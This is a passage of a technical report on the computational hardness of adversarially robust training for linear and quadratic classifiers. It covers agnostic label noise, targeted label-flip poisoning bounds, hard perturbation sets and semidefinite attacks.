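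They also apply the result to ordinary gradient training from a random start. If training changes fewer than half of the initial activation patterns, and the ones that change are random, it ends at a point whose loss is within the same √(log 2n) factor of the global optimum. They check this assumption for gradient descent on random data and on handwritten digits, but do not prove it in general.

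## Identifying hardness that comes from label noise, the perturbation set or a nonlinear classifier

Robust training is easy when the classifier is linear, the loss is convex and each example has its own ℓ2 or ℓ∞ perturbation. It can become hard, even without a joint perturbation or a worst case inside the dual, if the learner counts errors instead of summing a convex loss, the allowed perturbations form a set that is difficult to search, or the classifier is nonlinear. A related problem, in which the adversary changes training labels, is also hard. Arguments below without a cited source are original to this report.

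### Counting errors instead of summing a loss

Suppose no linear classifier fits all the data, and the learner wants as few robust errors as possible. A robust error is an example that some allowed perturbation makes w misclassify, which happens when y_i w·x_i ≤ r‖w‖∗, where r is the perturbation radius. If we scale the data so that every example has norm at most 1, and scale w so that ‖w‖∗ = 1, the condition becomes y_i w·x_i ≤ γ, where γ is the radius after scaling the data.

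*The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2020) uses this observation to equate robust learning of halfspaces (linear classifiers) with learning under a margin γ. "Agnostic" means the labels may be wrong in any pattern, and "proper" means the algorithm must return a linear classifier.

Minimising the number of robust errors exactly is intractable, so the goal is relaxed in two ways. The learner's classifier is judged at a slightly smaller radius, (1 − ν)γ, and it may make up to 1 + ε times as many errors as the best classifier makes at radius γ.

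Minimising a convex loss does not achieve this goal. Suppose 40 examples lie at 0.011 on a line and one lies at −1, all labelled +1, and let γ = 0.01. With w = 1, only the example at −1 is a robust error. Now consider the robust hinge loss near w = 0:

- Moving w to the right by a small u lowers the loss of the 40 examples by 0.04u in total and raises that of the distant example by 1.01u.
- Moving w to the left by u raises the loss of the 40 examples by 0.84u in total and lowers that of the distant example by 0.99u.

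The loss is convex, so its minimum is at a negative w, which misclassifies 40 of the 41 examples. The argument uses only the slopes at zero, so it also holds for the logistic loss. A penalty on the size of w can move w closer to zero but cannot make it positive. For small γ, the number of errors on datasets like this one can be almost 1/(2γ) times the minimum possible number.

Convex training cannot do much worse than that. Suppose a classifier w* with ‖w*‖∗ = 1 makes k robust errors at radius γ, and the learner minimises the hinge loss at radius (1 − ν)γ. At w = w*/(νγ), every example that w* gets right has a worst-case score of at least 1 and so no loss. Each of the other k examples has a loss of at most (1 + γ)/(νγ), because its score under w* is at least −1. Every robust error has a loss of at least 1, so the minimiser of the hinge loss makes at most k(1 + γ)/(νγ) errors. Convex training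 is fast, but this error bound grows roughly in proportion to 1/γ.

### Guessing which examples to trust

Diakonikolas and colleagues reach a factor of 1 + ε for any fixed ε, but their algorithm's running time is exponential in 1/γ². The algorithm uses an online learner, which receives examples one at a time and updates w in response. If some classifier has margin γ on all of these examples, a known online learner fails to reach margin (1 − ν)γ at most M times. M is of order p/(ν²γ²) for ℓp perturbations with finite p ≥ 2, and of order (log d)/(ν²γ²) for ℓ∞.

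Wrong labels would mislead the online learner, so the algorithm guesses which examples to show it:

1. Run the online learner on the examples collected so far to get a w.
2. List the examples that are robust errors for w at radius (1 − ν)γ. If there are none, return w. Otherwise, return w with probability 1/2.
3. If the algorithm has not stopped, add a random example from the list to the collection and go back to step 1. After M + 1 rounds, return the current w.

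Let k be the number of errors the best classifier makes. If w makes more than (1 + ε)k errors, the best classifier is right on at least a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the examples w gets wrong. A random choice from the list is therefore safe with probability at least ε/2. If every choice is safe, the online learner cannot fail more than M times, so the algorithm must eventually return a good w. One run succeeds with probability at least (ε/4)^(M+1), and the algorithm repeats the run often enough to make success likely.

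With ε = ν = 0.1, the running time is 2^O(1/γ²)·poly(d/η) for fixed p and d^O(1/γ²)·poly(1/η) for ℓ∞, where η is the extra error allowed for learning from a random sample. For ℓ∞, the base is d rather than 2 because M contains a factor of log d. At γ = 0.1, the exponent is a constant multiple of 100, so these running times matter more for theory than for practice.

### The matching lower bound

For ℓ∞ perturbations, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the exponent 1/γ² is essentially the best possible, assuming the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis. Specifically, for some small constant ν, no proper learner with a factor of 1.5 runs in time f(1/γ)·d^o(1/γ²)·poly(1/η) for any function f. The hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP, is that no 2^o(N)-time algorithm can distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas on N variables from those in which every assignment violates at least some fixed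 fraction of the clauses.

The proof starts from Label Cover, where the task is to choose a label for each of k vertices so that the labels satisfy a set of constraints. Trying every choice takes time N^O(k), where N is now the size of the instance, and under the hypothesis no algorithm is much faster. In the learning problem, each pair of a vertex and a label becomes a coordinate, and a labelling becomes a vector w with weight 1/k on the coordinate of each vertex and its chosen label.

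The training examples test many constraints at once. Each constraint involves Δ vertices, and if their labels agree, a linear map adds their weights in one coordinate. A perfect labelling then gives k/Δ coordinates of size Δ/k, while a labelling with no agreement leaves k coordinates of size 1/k. The examples sum these coordinates with random signs. For k = 100 and Δ = 4, the sum has a typical size of 0.2 for a perfect labelling (25 coordinates of 0.04) and 0.1 for one with no agreement (100 coordinates of 0.01). A perfect labelling therefore achieves a given margin much more often.

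The margin γ in this construction is of order 1/√k, so k is of order 1/γ², and a learner with a smaller exponent would solve Label Cover too quickly. Earlier reductions tested only a few coordinates at a time, and their margins, of order 1/k, were too small to prove this bound.

For fixed p, a matching lower bound follows from the same researchers' earlier work on the ℓ2 margin. That work rules out every constant approximation factor, whereas the ℓ∞ proof rules out only factors below 2. The ℓ∞ result also leaves open whether a learner could be faster if ν is large or if it may return a nonlinear classifier.

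The difficulty depends on how the wrong labels arise. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) considers data that some halfspace robustly separates before each label is flipped independently with the same probability, below 1/2. For any ℓp perturbation, it gives a polynomial-time algorithm for learning a halfspace whose robust error on the noisy labels exceeds the flip probability by as little as desired. In the example with 41 points, a single wrong label caused all the harm because it belonged to the most distant point, and random noise is no more likely to flip that label than any other.

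### Flipping labels to change one prediction

An adversary may also alter the training labels but not the features. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who wants a particular test point, the target, to receive a chosen label. The problem is to find the smallest number of label flips after which some linear classifier fits the whole training set and gives the target the chosen label.

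This is also a problem of counting errors, because for a given classifier the attacker has to flip exactly the training labels that the classifier gets wrong. The smallest number of flips is therefore the smallest number of training errors among classifiers that label the target as the attacker wants.

Gupta and colleagues prove that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, meaning that the problem is NP-hard and also in NP. The reduction is from vertex cover, the problem of finding the smallest set of vertices that touches every edge of a graph. Let e_v be the vector with a 1 in the coordinate of vertex v and zeros elsewhere, and let e_0 be the same for one extra coordinate. The training data are

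- e_v, labelled −1, for each vertex v
- e_u + e_v + e_0, labelled +1, for each edge {u, v}.

The target is e_0, and the attacker wants it to have the label −1.

Given a vertex cover, the attacker flips the labels of its vertices. The classifier with weight 3 on those vertices, −1 on the other vertices and −1 on the extra coordinate then fits every example. In particular, each edge has at least one endpoint in the cover, so its example has a score of at least 3 − 1 − 1 = 1.

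Conversely, take any w that labels the target −1, so w_0 < 0. If w classifies the example for edge {u, v} correctly, then w_u + w_v + w_0 ≥ 0, so w_u or w_v is positive and w misclassifies that vertex. So for every edge, w misclassifies either the edge or at least one of its endpoints. The misclassified vertices, together with one endpoint of each misclassified edge, therefore form a vertex cover no larger than the number of errors. The triangle's smallest vertex cover has two vertices, so the attacker needs two flips.

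The published proof has a gap because the paper allows the classifier to have an intercept b. With every weight equal to 9 and b = −10, the classifier outputs −1 on the vertex examples, 17 on the edge examples and −1 on the target. It fits every original label and gives the target the attacker's label, so the attacker doesn't need to flip any labels for any graph. The reduction is correct if b is fixed at 0.

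Adding one copy of the zero vector, labelled +1, for each vertex of the graph repairs the reduction for classifiers with an intercept b. If b < 0, the classifier gets every copy wrong, so it makes at least as many errors as there are vertices in the smallest vertex cover. If b ≥ 0, the argument for b = 0 still works, because a vertex with positive weight still gets a positive value. In the other direction, the classifier built from a cover can use b = 1/2.

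The same data can be used to prove that minimising the number of robust errors exactly is NP-hard. The proof uses classifiers without an intercept and adds the target to the training set, labelled −1, in more copies than there are other examples, so that the best classifier has to get it right. The smallest number of errors then equals the size of the smallest vertex cover. The classifier built from a cover has scores of at least 1 on the examples it gets right, and the absolute values of its weights sum to at most 3|V| + 1. An ℓ∞ perturbation of radius below 1/(3|V| + 1) therefore causes no further errors. This radius shrinks as the graph grows, so the result is consistent with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time for each fixed γ and fixed approximation factor.

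### Bounding the number of flips in practice

In a fixed dimension, one can find the smallest number of flips by listing every labelling that a linear classifier can produce. Without an intercept, the number of these labellings has the same upper bound as the number of vertices of a zonotope. For a handwritten-digit dataset that Gupta and colleagues use, which has 1,404 examples in 16 dimensions, this bound is above 10^35.

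Their tool, RobustRange, computes upper and lower bounds because the exact method, an integer program with one 0-1 variable per training label, is too slow for large datasets. For the lower bound, it splits the data into parts, solves the integer program on each and adds the results. The sum can't exceed the true number because any set of flips that works for the whole dataset also works for each part. For the upper bound, RobustRange adds n + 1 copies of the target with the attacker's label, trains with a convex loss and counts the errors on the original data.

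The researchers tested RobustRange on 15 datasets. They also flipped the labels found for the upper bound and retrained, to see how often the target got the attacker's label:

| Dataset | Training examples | Average lower bound | Average upper bound | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 4 or 0 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.79 | 17% |
| Letters, D or O | 1,335 | 0.68 | 38.16 | 55% |
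| Loan applications | 11,200 | 111.21 | 3,548.16 | 93% |
| Tweets, word counts | 18,000 | 7.70 | 4,256.26 | 100% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87.19 | 2,542.06 | 33% |

For one image of a 0, two flips were enough for some linear classifier to misclassify it as a 4. However, the bounds are usually far apart, and the average lower bound is below one flip on 11 of the 15 datasets. The success rates also vary widely. A small number of flips guarantees that some suitable classifier exists, but ordinary training may produce a different one.

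The upper bounds can also overstate how many labels an attacker must flip, because they count every error of the chosen classifier, including errors that any linear classifier would make on non-separable data. An attacker who knows the training procedure does not have to remove those errors. Gupta and colleagues compare RobustRange with IP-Relabel, an earlier method that uses such knowledge. On a sentiment dataset of 6,920 examples, IP-Relabel flipped 67 labels on average and succeeded for 61% of test points, while RobustRange flipped 1,758 and succeeded for 99%. However, IP-Relabel found an answer for every test point on only two of the 15 datasets.

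### Perturbation sets that are hard to search

The perturbation set can also be an obstacle, even when the labels are correct. Suppose some linear classifier robustly separates the data, but the adversary may move x_i anywhere in a general set U(x_i), such as the rotations and translations of an image. Montasser and colleagues first observe that one can replace each set by its convex hull, which contains all weighted averages of its points. If w gives every point of U(x_i) a positive score, it does the same for every weighted average.

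Whether training is easy then depends on a separation oracle for these convex sets. Given a point z, the oracle confirms that z is in U(x_i) or returns a hyperplane that separates z from the set. Montasser and colleagues prove that, with an efficient oracle, one can find a robust classifier in polynomial time by using the ellipsoid method twice. For a fixed w, the first use finds the point of U(x_i) with the lowest score. If that score is not positive, the point gives a linear constraint that w violates, and the second use takes this constraint to search for a better w.

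They also prove that an approximate separation oracle is necessary even to compute the robust 0-1 loss of a given halfspace. Suppose an algorithm could tell whether a set crosses any given hyperplane. By shifting the hyperplane, we could find the largest value of any linear function over the set. A standard equivalence in convex optimisation then gives an approximate separation oracle.

This necessity result is about evaluating a classifier. Training could in principle be easier, but the same obstacle arises when perturbations add a vector from a fixed set. Let U(x) = x + B, where B is convex, closed and bounded, and take a single example labelled +1. A robust w exists exactly when the origin is outside x + B, or equivalently, −x is outside B. An algorithm that decides whether a robust w exists therefore also decides whether any given point is in B.

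For some sets B, this is NP-hard. Given n signs s_1, …, s_n, let the adversary add s_i s_j to the coordinate for each pair i < j, and let B be the convex hull of all these perturbations. For n = 3, B is a tetrahedron with corners (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). If w has weight 1 on each edge of a graph G and 0 on the other pairs, the adversary can change the score by as much as

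min over s of Σ s_i s_j = |E| − 2M(G),

where the sum is over the edges. On the triangle, this is 3 − 4 = −1. By the standard result that Khot and Naor quote, an algorithm that tests membership in B would let us minimise linear functions over B, and so compute M(G). Robust linear training on a single example is therefore NP-hard for this set. Max-Cut reappears here although no perturbation acts on more than one example.

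The ℓp balls avoid this difficulty because linear functions are easy to maximise over them. A learner can replace a difficult set with an easier one that contains it. Any classifier it finds that is robust to the larger set is also robust to the original, but it may find none even when one exists for the original set.

### Quadratic classifiers

A degree-2 polynomial classifier uses the sign of g(x) = x'Ax + b·x + c, where A is a symmetric matrix. It is a linear classifier on an enlarged feature space that includes all the products x_i x_j. As x varies within a cube, these products vary within a set much like B above, so a simple perturbation set for the input can become a difficult one in the enlarged space.

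The quadratic form is visible if we expand g at a perturbed point:

g(x + δ) = g(x) + (2Ax + b)·δ + δ'Aδ.

If A = 0, an ℓ∞ adversary only needs to match the sign of each entry of b. Otherwise it has to maximise a quadratic over a cube, which includes Max-Cut when A is a graph Laplacian.

Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, study training under such perturbations, assuming that some classifier of the degree being learned robustly separates the data. They prove that linear classifiers can be learned efficiently with no loss in the radius. For degree 2, they prove hardness by reduction from quadratic programming over signs, the problem of maximizing p(s) = Σ_{i<j} a_ij s_i s_j over s in {−1, 1}^d. Max-Cut is the special case in which every a_ij is −1 or 0.

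Training can be easy even when the adversary's problem is hard, because the learner can choose a different classifier. For instance, a constant polynomial is always robust on a single training example. Awasthi and colleagues therefore construct on the order of d² labelled points that force every polynomial with no training errors to be close to p(x) − t, where t is one extra coordinate.

One of these points is x = 0, t = 2r, with label −1. The worst perturbation lowers t to r and moves x to where p(x) is largest, so the classifier's value becomes r² max p(s) − r. The classifier is robust at this point exactly when max p(s) < 1/r. Checking robustness with r = 1/s₀ therefore tests whether the maximum is below a chosen threshold s₀. For the triangle, p = −(x_1 x_2 + x_1 x_3 + x_2 x_3) has maximum 1, so the classifier is robust at this point for every r below 1.

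The theorem assumes NP ≠ RP, where RP contains the problems that a randomised algorithm solves in polynomial time without ever wrongly answering yes. If it is hard to approximate quadratic programming to within a factor H, then it is hard to distinguish the case where some degree-2 polynomial withstands perturbations of radius r on all the points from the case where none withstands even a radius of order r/√H. Theorem 6.1 of the paper states a wider range of radii than the underlying Theorem 6.3 supports. Arora and others proved that H is at least some fixed power of log d, under the stronger assumption that not every problem in NP has a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm.

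Allowing more errors does not remove the hardness if the learner must be robust at the full radius. For any robust error rate below 1/4, it is hard to distinguish data that some degree-2 polynomial classifies with no robust errors from data on which every degree-2 polynomial exceeds that rate.

### Accepting a smaller radius

The learner can train in polynomial time if it accepts a radius smaller by a factor of order √(log d). Awasthi and colleagues solve a semidefinite relaxation of the adversary's problem, then turn its vectors into numbers with a random Gaussian projection. The product of any two numbers equals, on average, the inner product of their vectors, so the average value of g is at least the true maximum over the cube. Each coordinate is typically at most about r in size, and the largest of the d coordinates is at most of order r√(log d).

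The resulting perturbation lies in a somewhat larger cube and is at least as damaging as the worst one in the original cube. If the relaxation finds no successful attack, none exists within radius r. For fixed perturbations, the training constraints are linear in the polynomial's coefficients, so the ellipsoid method can use this search for attacks to train the classifier.

Losing a factor in the radius means losing the square of that factor in the value of a quadratic form, so removing the loss would require improving on the best known approximation factor for quadratic programming, which is of order log d. The constant factor 2/π from semidefinite rounding does not apply, because the matrix A need not be positive semidefinite.

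An ℓ2 adversary is easier to handle because it maximises a quadratic over a single ball, a problem the S-lemma reduces to a semidefinite program. Awasthi and colleagues note that their training method works for any ℓp norm in which adversarial perturbations can be found efficiently. Degree-2 classifiers can therefore be trained efficiently under ℓ2 perturbations with no loss in the radius, up to numerical precision.

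A two-layer ReLU network leads to a similar search. Each absolute value |t| in the network's output equals the maximum of yt over y in [−1, 1], so the objective contains products of y and the perturbation. Awasthi and colleagues tested a semidefinite attack of this kind on a robustly trained handwritten-digit classifier with 1,024 hidden units. They compared it with projected gradient descent, the standard local-search attack, and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3.

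The semidefinite attack succeeded on 297 of 300 images where gradient descent had succeeded, and on 244 of 800 where gradient descent had failed. When a local search fails to find an attack, that is therefore only weak evidence that a nonlinear classifier is robust. The semidefinite attack is slow, taking about 200 seconds per semidefinite program on a desktop computer, and it has no worst-case guarantee for networks.

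### The cases compared

In the table, η is the additional error allowed for sampling, and the algorithms are the best that the cited works describe.

| Problem | Source of hardness | Assumption | Best algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors or label flips, exactly | Choosing which labels to give up | P ≠ NP | Integer programming, or enumeration in a fixed dimension |
| Nearly fewest robust errors, ℓp with fixed p | The same choice, with margin γ | Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis | 2^O(1/γ²)·poly(d/η) |
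| Nearly fewest robust errors, ℓ∞ | The same choice, with margin γ | Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis | d^O(1/γ²)·poly(1/η) |
| Robust linear training on separable data, general perturbation set | Maximising a linear function over the set | P ≠ NP, for products of signs | Polynomial time with a separation oracle |
| Degree-2 polynomial classifier, ℓ∞ | Maximising a quadratic over a cube | NP ≠ RP | Polynomial time, at a radius smaller by a factor of order √(log d) |
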